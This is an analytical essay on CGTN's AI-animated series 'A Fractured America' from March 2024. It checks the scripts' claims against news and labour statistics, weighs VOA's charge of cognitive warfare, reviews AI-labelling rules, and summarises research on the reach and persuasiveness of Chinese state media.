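# "A Fractured America": CGTN's AI-generated video series about the United States

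## What CGTN published in March 2024

"A Fractured America" is a series of animated videos in English about the United States, made with generative AI (software that produces text, images, speech or video from instructions). The Chinese state broadcaster China Global Television Network (CGTN) began publishing it on 17 March 2024, less than eight months before the American presidential election. Each video lasts a little over a minute. The videos portray a country in decline, with strikes, arms makers who profit from war, and a dream of success that only the rich can still achieve.

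CGTN is the international arm of China Central Television, the national broadcaster. Both belong to China Media Group, which answers to the Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party. The network grew out of an English-language channel launched in 2000 and took its present name at the end of 2016. In 2018 the US Department of Justice decided that CGTN must register as an agent of the Chinese government and the Party. The head of its American operation complied, and wrote in the filing that the network was editorially independent. In 2021 the British regulator Ofcom fined CGTN £225,000 for breaking Ofcom's rules on fairness, privacy and impartiality.

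The series appeared in CGTN's opinion section under the byline First Voice. *China's Cognitive Warfare Campaign Targets Americans with AI Generated Cartoons*, by the US government's international broadcaster Voice of America, called First Voice a technologically advanced unit of CGTN. CGTN's pages for the series name no writer, animator or editor.

All this makes CGTN overt state media, an outlet that a state openly runs and that publishes under its own name. In a covert influence operation, the organisers hide who they are, for instance behind fake accounts or invented news sites. *Guerrilla influencers and AI news anchors*, Ruby Osman's column for the London newspaper City AM, gives an example of such concealment from February 2023, when the research firm Graphika identified videos of AI-generated newsreaders presenting for a fictitious outlet called "Wolf News". It was unclear who had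 produced them. CGTN, by contrast, published each script of "A Fractured America" on its website under its own name, with an email address for readers who wanted to write for the opinion section.

Whether a publisher hides its identity is separate from whether it hides its use of AI. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), a study of India and Taiwan, classifies AI propaganda by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the material promotes or disparages someone. The Indian creators in the study often made their use of AI obvious, partly to lower their legal and reputational risks, and they wanted to persuade more than to deceive. By this classification, the CGTN series is derogatory and its use of AI is fairly obvious. VOA noticed that only the first episode carried an "AI-generated" notice, but viewers are unlikely to mistake a cartoon for news footage.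 Unlike a forged recording, which misleads by passing for a real one, a cartoon can mislead only through what its makers say and leave out, so the scripts are what need checking.

CGTN printed three of the scripts in full. Those for the episodes on strikes and on the American Dream are about 150 words each, and the one for the episode on the arms industry is about 180. In an editor's note above each script, CGTN presents the series as a response to "the frequent chaos of America's democratic disturbances", without specifying which disturbances. The scripts' few factual claims are largely accurate. Most of the rest is opinion, and some of it is insinuation.

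### "American workers in Tumult"

CGTN published *American workers in Tumult* (2024) on 17 March at 11:32 a.m. Beijing time. The episode is set in the United States in 2023, on what the narrator calls a red-letter day for workers, with more than 453,000 of them holding signs in city streets and hotel lobbies. According to the episode, inflation caused by the Federal Reserve (the American central bank) and conflicts abroad has squeezed workers' pay, while the rich have kept "cashing in". The strikes are presented as a direct response to flaws in an economy built around finance, and elected leaders as no help: "Politicians talk sweet, but then high-five the high rollers." A badge in the colours of the American flag cracks down the middle to represent the country's damaged reputation, and the episode ends with the workers' hopes fading.

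The strikes happened, although VOA called them fictional. Even the number has a traceable origin. Dazio and Dovarganes (2023), in *Health care workers kick off 3-day strike in multiple states*, reported for the Associated Press on 4 October 2023 that at least 453,000 workers had taken part in 312 strikes so far that year. Their source was Johnnie Kallas, the director of the Labor Action Tracker, a database of strikes at Cornell University. A roundup that the Associated Press published the same week has the same figure, an account of rolling strikes at hotels in Southern California, and an opening that sets the year's strikes against soaring living costs and rising inequality. That is most of the script's raw material in one place. CGTN cites no source, but this wire copy is a probable one. (The hotel workers picketed outside the buildings, not in the lobbies.)

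If so, the figure was five months old when CGTN used it, and better ones were available. By mid-February 2024 the Labor Action Tracker had finished its full 2023 count. Fortune (2024) gave the total as 539,000 workers, up 141 percent from 224,000 the year before, and a release on Newswise put the number of stoppages at 470. A week later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2023* (2024) gave the official count of 458,900 workers in 33 stoppages. The Bureau counts only stoppages that involve at least 1,000 workers and last at least one weekday shift, so its number of stoppages is much smaller. It also does not separate strikes from lockouts, in which the employer shuts the workers out.

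"Over 453,000" is true by both counts, though it is 86,000 below Cornell's. The low figure is odd for propaganda about labour unrest, since a larger one would have served it better and could have been found with a web search. This suggests haste, or a script drafted the previous autumn, rather than invention.

The script is weaker on the context of the number. Its "red-letter day" presents a year of separate disputes as if half a million people had walked out together. "Spiking inflation" is also a poor description of 2023. Gallup's *More in U.S. Say Inflation Is Causing Financial Hardship* notes that the inflation rate had peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022 and by April 2023 was at its lowest in about two years, although households were still feeling the accumulated rise in prices. The script also leaves out the history of strikes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2023 had more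 major stoppages than any year since 2000, and about twice the average of the past two decades. But 1952 had 470, some fourteen times as many as in 2023.

The CGTN episode gives a bleak interpretation of the strikes and doesn't mention any gains won by strikers. Alexander Colvin, dean of Cornell's School of Industrial and Labor Relations, said in the Newswise release that the same strikes showed a union resurgence that was shifting power back toward labour. There was evidence for his view when the 453,000 figure first appeared. The Associated Press roundup reports that Hollywood's writers had just approved a new contract after five months on strike, and that two Los Angeles hotel companies had reached agreements with their staff.

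### "Unmasking the real threat"

The next day, CGTN published *Unmasking the real threat* (2024), a video lasting one minute and 18 seconds. It opens in Vergennes, Vermont, a small town where life is "pleasantly slow" until the people speak out against a military facility. The narrator then turns to the broader "military-industrial complex", the phrase that President Dwight Eisenhower made famous in 1961 for the alliance between the armed forces and arms makers.

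The episode introduces the members of this alliance one at a time. It describes defence contractors as "turning global conflicts into cash", while members of Congress give them large sums of taxpayers' money and take a share. Scientists work with their new funding, and think tanks sell war to the public as security. The episode presents people in Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya, Syria and Palestine as the main victims. According to VOA, the Earth then explodes, and the picture moves to the Statue of Liberty as the narrator says the real threat is "right here, in the U.S."

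The mention of Vergennes very likely refers to a protest at the town's Collins Aerospace plant. On 15 January 2024, two months before the video, about 50 people blocked the plant's three entrances during a shift change, the Vermont news site VTDigger (2024) reported. Collins is a subsidiary of RTX, the defence company formerly called Raytheon, which makes parts for the F-35 fighter and for Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. The *Vergennes Police Log for Jan. 18*, published in the local paper, the Addison Independent, also records a peaceful demonstration by about five dozen protesters, which officers watched for almost two and a half hours without taking action. The script gives no date and does not name the plant, but the town and the target match.

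CGTN's script presents a protest against US policy in the Gaza war as a revolt against the American military economy as a whole. The demonstrators wanted the United States to stop arming Israel and called for a permanent ceasefire. In the script, they object to the "unchecked power" of the facility itself. The script never mentions Israel, and Palestine is the last name in a list of five.

The script also exaggerates the size of the protest by presenting "the people here in Vergennes" as united. About 50 or 60 people protested at the plant, and VTDigger's reporter saw at least ten others, apparently arriving for work, who had to turn their cars around. Some of them honked and swore at the protesters. The script calls the plant a "military facility", but it is a private company's factory.

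Two of the remaining claims are ordinary fact: Congress votes the money for weapons, and universities take defence funding for research. The line that members of Congress are "sure to get a piece of the action" insinuates personal profit, but the script names no member, contract or payment. It names no think tank either, and the slogan it attributes to them, that more war equals more security, is the writers' own caricature. The closing judgement about where the real threat lies is an opinion that no record could confirm or refute.

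### "American Dream or American Mirage?"

CGTN's *American Dream or American Mirage?* (2024) followed on the evening of 19 March. CGTN's page gives no running time, but the script is about as long as the one on strikes. The narrator moves from New York at New Year to drug use in the streets, people who have lost their homes in a fire, inflation, prisons and student debt. The argument is plainest in the editor's note, which divides the country into a rich America and a poor one and says that hardening class lines have shattered the promise of success through effort. The script consists largely of questions, nine of them in about 150 words, which imply claims without stating them, such as "Education or indentured servitude?"

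One sentence does cite a source for its claim, a Gallup poll in which six out of ten Americans "feel the pinch" of inflation. Gallup's *Economic Mood Improves, but Inflation Still Vexing Americans* reports that 63 percent of adults surveyed in January 2024 said recent price rises had caused their family financial hardship. A Gallup poll nine months earlier also fits, at 61 percent. The January survey is the more likely source because it is more recent, but the sentence is accurate either way. "The pinch" is also an apt description, since 46 of the 63 percent reported moderate hardship that did not threaten their standard of living.

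The episode leaves out the good news in the January release: Gallup's index of economic confidence, though still negative, had reached its highest point in two years. More surprisingly, it also leaves out figures that would have been much better evidence of two Americas than the national average. Gallup found that 30 percent of lower-income Americans called the hardship severe, against 10 percent of those with high incomes.

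In the passage about a fire, the narrator says that people who lost their homes will not get them back, and continues: "But strangely, the flames didn't touch the rich. Coincidence?" The script does not identify the fire or give a place or date. It could be the fire that destroyed Lahaina, Hawaii, in August 2023, but others would also fit, and without a place nobody can check whose houses burned. Taken literally, the lines mean only that some fire somewhere spared some rich people, but they imply that somebody arranged it. Of everything in the three scripts, this passage relies most on insinuation and comes closest to a conspiracy theory.

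The lines on drugs are similar. The narrator says that New York cheers for its "rights" and that those rights have led to decay and addiction. This may allude to the state's legalisation of cannabis in 2021, but the script names no law or drug and offers nothing to connect rights with addiction. Prisons and student debt are familiar subjects of argument among Americans, but the script gives no figures on either. It adds only wordplay ("Justice or just us?") and a reference to the "trail of tears", the forced removal of Native American peoples in the 1830s, which it uses as a metaphor for the common man's disappointments.

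### Releases, platforms and production

VOA reported at the time that CGTN was releasing new episodes daily, which it did for three days. CGTN's *American dream or American mirage?* (2024), a further page dated 20 March, presents the third episode again. No fourth episode has come to light in English or Chinese. Osman, looking back over a month of the series, lists its themes as class divides, labour disputes and the military-industrial complex, which are the subjects of the three known videos.

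One small reason for doubt is that VOA wrote that the series played on immigration, gun control and the cost of healthcare, among other things, but none of these topics comes up in any of the scripts. The journalists may have been thinking of the pictures, of episodes that have since disappeared, or of the usual themes of such propaganda. They individually describe only the same three episodes.

CGTN published the series on its website, YouTube and Western social media platforms, according to VOA. All the narration is in English. Versions with Mandarin subtitles, but no Mandarin voice track, appeared on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media platform. Because the Chinese government blocks YouTube and the main Western platforms in China, VOA inferred that the series was not aimed primarily at a domestic audience. That seems right, though the subtitles indicate that CGTN wanted to reach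 Chinese speakers too. The use of English also doesn't mean the series was aimed only at Americans. Osman places it within a wider effort by China's English-language media, at a time when Beijing is also courting countries of the Global South.

CGTN has disclosed very little about how it made the videos. An alternative page for the first episode, CGTN (2024), uses the phrase "AI-animated video series", while the pages with the full scripts use only "animated". None of them mentions a tool, a model or a studio. VOA attributed the episodes to generative AI and described the narrator as a robotic female voice. Osman found the results glossy but uneven, in places "outright bizarre", and the voiceover poor. This is consistent with software generating the pictures, movement and speech, and people choosing and editing the results. How much was done by hand is unknown and cannot be determined from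 the look of the videos. Lindsay Gorman, who led work on technology and geopolitics at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, told VOA that traditional animation techniques could have produced everything in them.

It is also unknown whether a language model wrote the scripts. Gorman took their English as an example of the fluency that AI can give propagandists who are not native speakers. The English is fluent but not quite native. The first episode describes workers on strike as "striking out", which to an American means failing. The third editor's note uses the phrase "class solidification", a word-for-word rendering of *jieceng guhua*, a stock phrase in Chinese discussions of social mobility, so at least that part of the text was probably first written in Chinese.

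## How journalists and researchers read the series

VOA treated "A Fractured America" as an attack on American society. Three specialists whom reporters consulted saw it mainly as a demonstration of cheap production, and Osman judged it as storytelling. CGTN described it as a response to American disorder. These four interpretations partly overlap, but they conflict over whether the videos deceived anyone.

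### Warfare, cheap production, storytelling or commentary

VOA called the series "playbook cognitive warfare", meaning the exploitation of an adversary nation's existing grievances to radicalise its people and break the society from within. Much about the series supports this description. Its language, platforms and election-year timing all suit an American audience, and CGTN chose subjects that many Americans are already angry about. By VOA's definition, true material would work as well as false material, and perhaps better, because viewers would recognise their own complaints. Similar language was still in use in 2026, when 1News' *China state media turns to AI to tell its story* placed Chinese AI animation in an "intensifying global info war", in which the United States is promising to push back harder against anti-American messages.

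VOA's account is weakest on First Voice's purpose, because its only evidence was the videos themselves. Their themes have a more ordinary source in the Party's domestic propaganda. The Wilson Center's *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda* examines 1,776 editorials about America that the Party newspaper People's Daily published between 2004 and 2023. It identifies three anti-American narratives, all of which state media have pushed harder since about 2018. One is that America is a dangerous hegemon that harms other countries, which is close to the message of CGTN's second episode. Another concerns America's moral and social failings, as does the third episode. The Party was addressing these messages to Chinese citizens. First Voice may have been trying to radicalise Americans, or it may simply have adapted the domestic messages into English-language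 cartoons.

VOA also has a stake in this contest, since the US government funds it to reach foreign audiences. That is a reason to check its reading, though not to dismiss it.

VOA's boldest claim was that the series marked the first time the Chinese government had "publicly used AI" to plant the idea of mass riots and civil disobedience among Americans. The word "publicly" matters because Microsoft had already reported covert Chinese use of AI images in 2023. Chinese state media had also used AI openly for years. VOA itself mentions the AI newsreaders that Xinhua, the state news agency, introduced in 2018 and the three-dimensional one that followed in 2020, but those were not aimed at Americans in particular. A closer comparison is an AI-generated Xinhua song about American debt, with a video of increasingly grotesque Uncle Sams, which Osman describes as part of the same effort. CGTN may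 well have been the first to openly publish AI animation against the United States, though perhaps only by weeks. The scripts do not support the separate claim about riots.

The specialists focused more on how the videos were made than on why. Henry Ajder, a British expert on generative AI, stressed in an Al Jazeera report of 29 March 2024 that the technology makes such material cheaper to produce at scale. Gorman similarly told VOA that AI spares CGTN from investing heavily in research and in staff who understand American society. Allie Funk, who directed research on technology and democracy at the human rights group Freedom House, told VOA that AI has made it easier for anyone with a financial or political motive to spread falsehoods.

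This argument holds even if the three cartoons were poor and everything in them was true. Daepp and colleagues found support for it in India and Taiwan. A political consultant in India showed them how to use AI prompts to make a video from a message that would once have been text or a still image. Fact-checkers in Taiwan saw content farms, which mass-produce posts to build audiences for sale, move from text into video. Daepp and colleagues consider easier video production and easier work across languages a bigger change than greater realism, because people could often already make convincing fakes with simple editing.

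The argument about a lower barrier applies less to CGTN, a state broadcaster with two decades of experience in English-language television, than to newcomers who could not overcome the old barrier. Funk's remarks, as VOA quoted them, are about AI disinformation in general and do not mention the series. Gorman's point about knowledge of American society is more specific, but most of the information in the script on strikes probably came from news agency reports that any writer could have read. Three videos of about a minute each are also a small sample for judging production at scale.

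Osman was more impressed by the series than the others were. Despite its faults, she put it "head and shoulders above the usual state media output", and she expected the pictures to get better, the language to sound more natural, and state media to find smarter ways of learning what foreign audiences respond to. She thought this kind of propaganda works because it draws on concerns many Americans really have.

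She cautions that better tools do not fix bad storytelling. Chinese outlets tend to report on China positively, which puts off foreigners who expect the media to criticise governments. She cites Zhao Qizheng, a former head of the State Council Information Office, who argued in 2020 for telling the full story of a country that was 70 percent brightness and 30 percent backwardness. That advice is hard to follow for journalists who increasingly write "for an audience of one", meaning the leadership.

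None of the three scripts mentions China. This fits Osman's remark that criticising the United States is easier than making a case for China, but her main reservation, which concerns excessive praise of China, hardly applies to this series. The idea of an "audience of one" is more relevant, because videos that repeat the themes of People's Daily might please a superior whether or not any American watched them. Osman does not apply this idea to the series, but it would explain the choice of subjects about as well as VOA's theory does.

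CGTN has explained the series only in its editor's notes, and did not answer questions from Al Jazeera. Its best defence is that the series is opinion about real American troubles, published openly in an opinion section, and that broadcasters everywhere comment on other countries. In the note to the second episode, CGTN even sides with the American public, complaining that the military-industrial complex "jeopardizes the interests of Americans" as well as world security. But although CGTN's stated reason for the series is the "chaos of America's democratic disturbances", no episode is about an election, a deadlocked Congress or an attack on a democratic institution.

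### The charge of fabrication

VOA accused the first two episodes of "fabricating reality" and described both the strikes and the anti-war protest as fictional. Coverage by the Associated Press and VTDigger shows that both happened. The strikes were also well publicized. In the first week of October 2023, the guest on *Strikes by Autoworkers* (2023), an episode of the University of Texas podcast This is Democracy, discussed the United Auto Workers walkout while it was still under way.

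VOA placed the protest in "a rural town in Virginia", but it was in "Vergennes, Vermont", according to the second sentence of CGTN's script. This mistake may help explain the larger one, because a journalist searching for an anti-war protest in rural Virginia would not have found the demonstration at the Collins plant, which a search for Vergennes would have turned up quickly.

VOA made smaller errors of the same sort. It wrote that the second episode claims the military controls the other branches of government, the media, academia and think tanks. The script doesn't mention the media or the Defense Department, and it describes a "web of elite alliances" in which Congress decides where the money goes. VOA also wrote that the third episode describes the American Dream as "decaying". The closest word in CGTN's script is "decay", which refers to the streets of New York.

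VOA's charge against the first two episodes was wrong. VOA may have been objecting to the staging, which turns a year of strikes into a single day, but that is exaggeration, which is how it described the third episode's treatment of "existing problems". Its charge against the first two was stronger. The error also gives CGTN an easy reply, since anyone who looks up the strikes will find that CGTN, not VOA, was right about them.

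VOA overlooked the passage that best fits its accusation, the third script's hint that somebody arranged for a fire to spare the rich.

No script urges people to riot, either. The only instructions to the viewer are phrases such as "Picture this" and "Meet the defense contractors". The first episode ends with the strikers' hopes fading, the second with a verdict on the United States, and the third with a question about whom the American Dream is for. The second portrays protesters warmly, but it shows them only raising their voices in the script and omits their most disobedient act, blocking the entrances to the plant. The pictures could conceivably have gone further than the words. However, the images described by VOA's journalists, who watched the videos, are a cracked badge, an exploding Earth and the Statue of Liberty, and the journalists would very likely have mentioned a riot.

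The scripts are more resigned than rebellious. They could still count as cognitive warfare in the broad sense of weakening an adversary by influencing its people's beliefs, because people who think nothing can improve may stop taking part in politics. They fit poorly with VOA's narrower definition, which requires an attempt to radicalise.

### The AI label

Viewers can also be misled about how a video was made. VOA saw an "AI-generated" caption in the upper left corner of the first episode. The later episodes had no such caption, but VOA drew no conclusion from this.

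CGTN's website has a similar pattern. CGTN called the series "AI-animated" on a page it posted at 7:52 p.m. Beijing time on 17 March, but only "animated" on the other four known pages. It updated the page with the first script at 6:07 p.m. the next day, a minute after the time shown on the second episode's page. An editor may have deleted "AI" from the other pages and missed one, or two people may have written different versions of the introduction. The update notice does not show what changed, but an archived copy of the script page from 17 March could settle the question. Both known notices of AI use, on the screen and on the website, belong to the first episode.

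YouTube did not require either of them. It announced its disclosure rule in *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* on 18 March 2024, the day after the series began. Creators must disclose AI-made content that a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene or event. The rule exempts animation, other clearly unrealistic material and the use of AI to write a script. YouTube said that the labels would appear over the following weeks and that it would consider penalties later.

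The announcement is unlikely to be why the caption disappeared. CGTN's page for the second episode was up by 6:06 p.m. Beijing time on 18 March, just after 3 a.m. at YouTube's headquarters in California, so CGTN had probably finished the episode before the rule was public.

One of YouTube's examples of content that requires disclosure, "synthetically generating a person's voice to narrate a video," comes close to describing the series. But the example is listed under using a realistic person's likeness, and YouTube's help page, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, refers more narrowly to cloning someone else's voice. The robotic narrator that VOA described would probably not qualify. The help page also exempts an AI-generated animation of a missile but not a realistic depiction of one fired at a real city, so CGTN's exploding Earth is clearly exempt. The same page requires disclosure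 of synthetic music, but whether CGTN generated any for the series is unknown.

The exemption for cartoons remains. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, the platform began adding labels automatically in May 2026 when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI. For animated content, any disclosure stays in the expanded description, which viewers have to open.

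Chinese rules are less clear on the point, and two sets were in force in March 2024. The older set dates from January 2020. It requires service providers and their users to conspicuously label "unreal" audio and video that they make with deep learning or virtual reality, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Regulations on Online Audio and Video Information Services* (2019). The same provision forbids false news, which suggests that its drafters had fakes in mind, although "unreal" taken literally covers every cartoon.

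The newer set, the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), took effect in January 2023. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label on generated content that "might cause confusion or mislead the public", and its examples include synthetic voices, face swaps and realistic virtual scenes. A cartoon seems unlikely to mislead anyone, though a synthetic narrator might. The duty falls on the provider of the AI service, and CGTN would be only a user if it made the videos with another company's tool. Article 18 bars anyone from removing a required label by technical means. CGTN would have broken that rule only if the later episodes had needed a label and someone had removed it, and there is no sign of that.

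Both sets of rules cover only services within China. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019) sets this limit for the older rules, and Digital Policy Alert's translation, *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, shows the same limit for the newer ones. The rules could therefore apply to the copies on WeChat but not to those on YouTube. VOA noted the Mandarin subtitles on the WeChat copies but did not say whether those copies had an AI caption.

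China has since closed most of the gap. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since September 2025, define such content as anything generated with AI, however unrealistic it looks. Anyone who publishes it on an online platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. If CGTN posted the same cartoons on WeChat now, it would have to declare them.

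The missing caption is therefore weak evidence that CGTN intended to deceive. Daepp and colleagues note that removing a watermark can indicate such an intention, but nobody has shown that CGTN removed anything from a finished video. It may only have stopped adding a notice that it probably had no obligation to include.

### Propaganda that does not need to deceive

The taxonomy that Daepp and colleagues published in September 2025 helps separate these issues. They built it from cases where people used AI to portray political candidates, and they reserve the word "deepfake" for one of its four categories.

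| | Obvious use of AI | Hidden use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | "Soft fake": a humorous or flattering portrayal, such as a candidate's cloned voice singing | "Auth fake": a serious portrayal that the candidate authorised, such as a speech dubbed into other languages |
| Derogatory | "Deep roast": mockery, such as a filter that replaces the user's face with that of an angry, chiding candidate | "Deepfake": a serious portrayal of something that never happened, such as a speech altered to include controversial statements |

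"A Fractured America" fits best among the deep roasts, though it stretches the category because its target is a country and it has little humor. The first episode's caption explicitly disclosed the use of AI. For the other two, the classification depends on their visual style. According to the study, creators sometimes label their work, but more often a cartoonish or hyperrealistic style makes the use of AI evident.

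That signal is weaker here than in the study's Indian examples. Viewers can't tell from a cartoon style that software drew the pictures, since, as Gorman said, traditional animation could have given the same result. A viewer who saw only the second episode could have thought human animators made it, but that mistake would not have misled them any more about Vermont.

For the interviews behind the taxonomy, Daepp and colleagues spoke to 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. The fact-checkers, journalists and officials among them had expected mostly deceptive fakes but saw relatively few. Some Indian creators preferred persuasion to deception. One of them, the political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav, said he deliberately made an image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that nobody would take it for real. He said that people who understood the narrative did not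 care whether it was real.

CGTN's reasons may have been different. The researchers interviewed creators only in India, and they found that legal and reputational worries did little to restrain foreign actors. CGTN is foreign to the United States, so an American defamation suit over a cartoon about the whole country is unlikely. But CGTN publishes under a lasting name, and a crude forgery could damage its reputation. The study shows that propagandists can have good reasons not to deceive, but it cannot show that CGTN acted on those reasons.

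The accounts the researchers heard in Taiwan may be a better guide to the series. People there spoke of "distortion", the effort to amplify some narratives and crowd out others. Tim Niven, a disinformation researcher, told the researchers that questions of fact apply to only "a subset of the content we see". Similarly, only a few sentences in CGTN's scripts could be fact-checked.

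## How many people the videos reached, and whether they persuaded

Nobody appears to have published an audience figure for "A Fractured America", although YouTube, X and Facebook show view counts on individual videos and anyone could have recorded them in March 2024. Al Jazeera's *China turns to AI in propaganda mocking the ‘American Dream’* comes closest, describing the segments as "shared far and wide on social media", but it gives no number of views or shares. VOA listed the platforms and Osman reviewed the videos, but neither gave numbers. No survey or experiment that used these videos has come to light either.

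It is not known how many people saw the series, how many reacted to it, or whether it changed anyone's mind. Studies of other Chinese media give some idea of what to expect, though much of this evidence applies poorly to three short cartoons.

### What followers and views would show

CGTN's follower total doesn't show how many followers saw any particular post. In *Strategies of Chinese State Media on Twitter*, Fan, Pan and Sheng tracked four Chinese state outlets from January 2013 to January 2020. CGTN gained the most followers after 2017, and by 2020 it had more than either Al Jazeera or the Russian state broadcaster RT. The researchers found little sign that fake accounts explained the growth. CGTN therefore probably had a large and mostly real following on the platform now called X, but those followers were spread around the world, and the count ended four years before the series.

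View counts would be better evidence, but the public ones don't show where viewers live, and CGTN makes English-language videos for Kenyans as well as Americans. Fake accounts can also inflate share counts. Microsoft's *Sophistication, scope, and scale* (2023) reproduces a post with 10,000 shares and one comment as an example of coordinated activity. The post carried a video urging Taiwan's government to surrender to Beijing. Nobody has reported checking whether fake accounts spread "A Fractured America".

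Many views don't necessarily mean political influence. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network that drew its views by exploiting interest in the war in Ukraine.

A view may also last only a few seconds. In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) gave Americans an imitation of the TikTok app and let most of them skip videos. Those who could skip watched an average of 27 percent of each Chinese state media clip. The third CGTN episode lasts 65 seconds, according to Al Jazeera, so 27 percent would be about 18 seconds. If the narrator speaks at an even pace, that is roughly when the script reaches New York's New Year celebrations. A viewer who left then would have missed the fire, the Gallup poll, the prisons and the student debt. Viewing times vary widely, though, and some people presumably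 watch to the end.

Incerti and colleagues also collected view counts from the real TikTok, which give a rough idea of how official Chinese videos perform. About 5 percent of 316 state media videos had reached 2.5 million views, compared with about 10 percent of videos by pro-China influencers. The sample began with searches for "#China" in February 2025, so it probably favours accounts that are easy to find. On YouTube, a 2019 CGTN video about the Hong Kong protests passed half a million views, apparently with help from the site's recommendations. These figures suggest that CGTN can reach a large audience, but they don't show whether these cartoons did.

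### Microsoft's figures

Al Jazeera's article discusses the series alongside Microsoft's finding that more than 230 state media employees were posing as influencers, with the capacity to reach 103 million people. That figure is not the series' audience. Microsoft published it in September 2023, six months before the series began, and it describes the potential reach of real people who present themselves as independent and hide their ties to the state.

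Microsoft's full report says the influencers have "a combined following of at least 103 million" across several platforms. This is not a count of individual people, because anyone who follows two of the influencers, or one influencer on two platforms, counts twice. The confusion between followers and people began with Microsoft's own summary, *China, North Korea pursue new targets while honing cyber capabilities*, which gives the figure as "103 million people".

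Al Jazeera also wrote that the influencers' talking points followed a script similar to that of the CGTN series. Microsoft, however, found that they posted mostly innocuous lifestyle content, with propaganda mixed in to soften China's image. One, known as Techy Rachel, usually covered Chinese technology but also denied that the Chinese balloon over the United States was for spying. The influencers' real connection to the series is that China Radio International, which recruited and funded many of them, has the same parent as CGTN, China Media Group.

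The Diplomat's *AI Propaganda and the China-US Race for Influence* (2025) describes the CGTN series' synthetic visuals and voiceovers as a strategy that, according to Microsoft, gains more engagement online. Microsoft's finding dates from 2023, before the series existed, and concerned still pictures posted by suspected covert Chinese accounts. Microsoft reported that these accounts had been posting AI-generated pictures since about March of that year, and that real users reposted them more often than the clumsier pictures of earlier campaigns. It gave no figure for the increase.

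Microsoft's next report on the subject, however, has a section headed "AI surges (but fails to sway)", and its closing pages describe the impact of AI content on audiences as low. The report, *Same targets, new playbooks*, came out in April 2024, only weeks after CGTN's series, but never mentions the cartoons. It deals mainly with covert actors, above all Storm-1376, also known as Spamouflage, a network that Microsoft links to the Chinese Communist Party.

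Microsoft also does not explain how it measured whether people were swayed. Its examples mostly describe content, such as a recording, probably synthetic, of the businessman Terry Gou endorsing a candidate in Taiwan's presidential election. YouTube acted before that recording reached many users, so the case is a better example of successful moderation than of unpersuasive AI. Microsoft also reported that the campaigns resonated to varying degrees, and warned that the experiments might prove effective later.

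One campaign in the 2024 report resembles the series in subject. In August 2023, Storm-1376 alleged that the US government had started the Hawaii wildfires to test a "weather weapon", and posted the claim in at least 31 languages with AI-generated pictures of burning roads and houses. CGTN's third script contains a similar insinuation about a fire, but CGTN mentions neither Hawaii nor a weapon. Suspicion about fires is common enough that the similarity doesn't show coordination.

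### What comparable operations achieved

The best-known precursors of the series are two videos of "Wolf News" presenters that Graphika identified in February 2023. One criticised the United States for failing to act on gun violence. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a Graphika report on AI in influence campaigns, notes that Spamouflage accounts promoted videos with AI newsreaders in 2023. Those videos were almost certainly made with a commercial tool from the British company Synthesia. Neither Osman nor Graphika's later report gives a view count for the Wolf News clips, so their fame shows only that they interested researchers and journalists.

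Firmer numbers exist for "Shadow Play", a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute exposed in December 2023. Its videos used AI-generated voiceovers and stock footage to present China as beating the United States in technology and trade. According to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, the channels gathered 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. They had published more than 4,500 videos, so each video averaged about 27,000 views. The total owed much to the number of videos, which a three-episode series could not match.

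Some Shadow Play videos had no comments, and Sadek and Fulde-Hardy think inauthentic accounts probably wrote many of the comments on others. It is also unclear whether Shadow Play was a state operation. Osman reports that a commercial actor appeared to run it, although the Australian researchers thought some state direction was possible.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed a wider set of covert campaigns, most of them Russian or Chinese, and concluded from engagement figures that AI-enabled operations still had limited ability to reach real audiences. AI had made production faster and cheaper, but the results often had poor grammar, stiff presenters and broken text. The closest case in format is Operation Undercut, a Russia-aligned campaign that posted AI-generated cartoons about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. The cartoons did not appear to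 spread beyond the accounts promoting them.

This record gives some reason to doubt that AI helped CGTN find an audience, but covert campaigns usually start with new or stolen accounts that few people follow, while CGTN already had millions of followers and a recognised name. Researchers are also more likely to discover clumsy campaigns than careful ones, which could make covert AI propaganda look less successful than it is. Posts that get little engagement can still be widely seen. Those of CopyCop, a Russian network of imitation news sites, received few reactions, yet VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, judged that the operation had achieved very high visibility.

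### Experiments on persuasion

The strongest evidence that Chinese state media can change minds comes from *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), an experiment by Daniel Mattingly of Yale University and five co-authors. Domino Theory's *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America's* reports 6,276 participants in 19 countries. The researchers randomly assigned people to watch Chinese government videos from CGTN, American government videos from VOA and its sister broadcasters, some of each, or videos about nature. Participants then chose between the Chinese and American political and economic models.

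The Chinese videos had a large effect. *Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco 2023), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that 54 percent of those who saw only Chinese videos preferred China's political model, compared with 16 percent of those who saw nature videos. The Diplomat (2024) gives the same figures, and a rise from 30 to 58 percent for the economic model. Domino Theory gives the 16 and 54 percent figures for the economic model, apparently by mistake. American videos raised support for the American political model by only 8 percentage points, perhaps because it was already high.

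In the researchers' more modest-sounding summary, the average respondent went from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. Both descriptions can be true, because participants answered on a six-point scale, where a small shift across the midpoint was enough to change which model they preferred. A large number of people seem to have made that shift.

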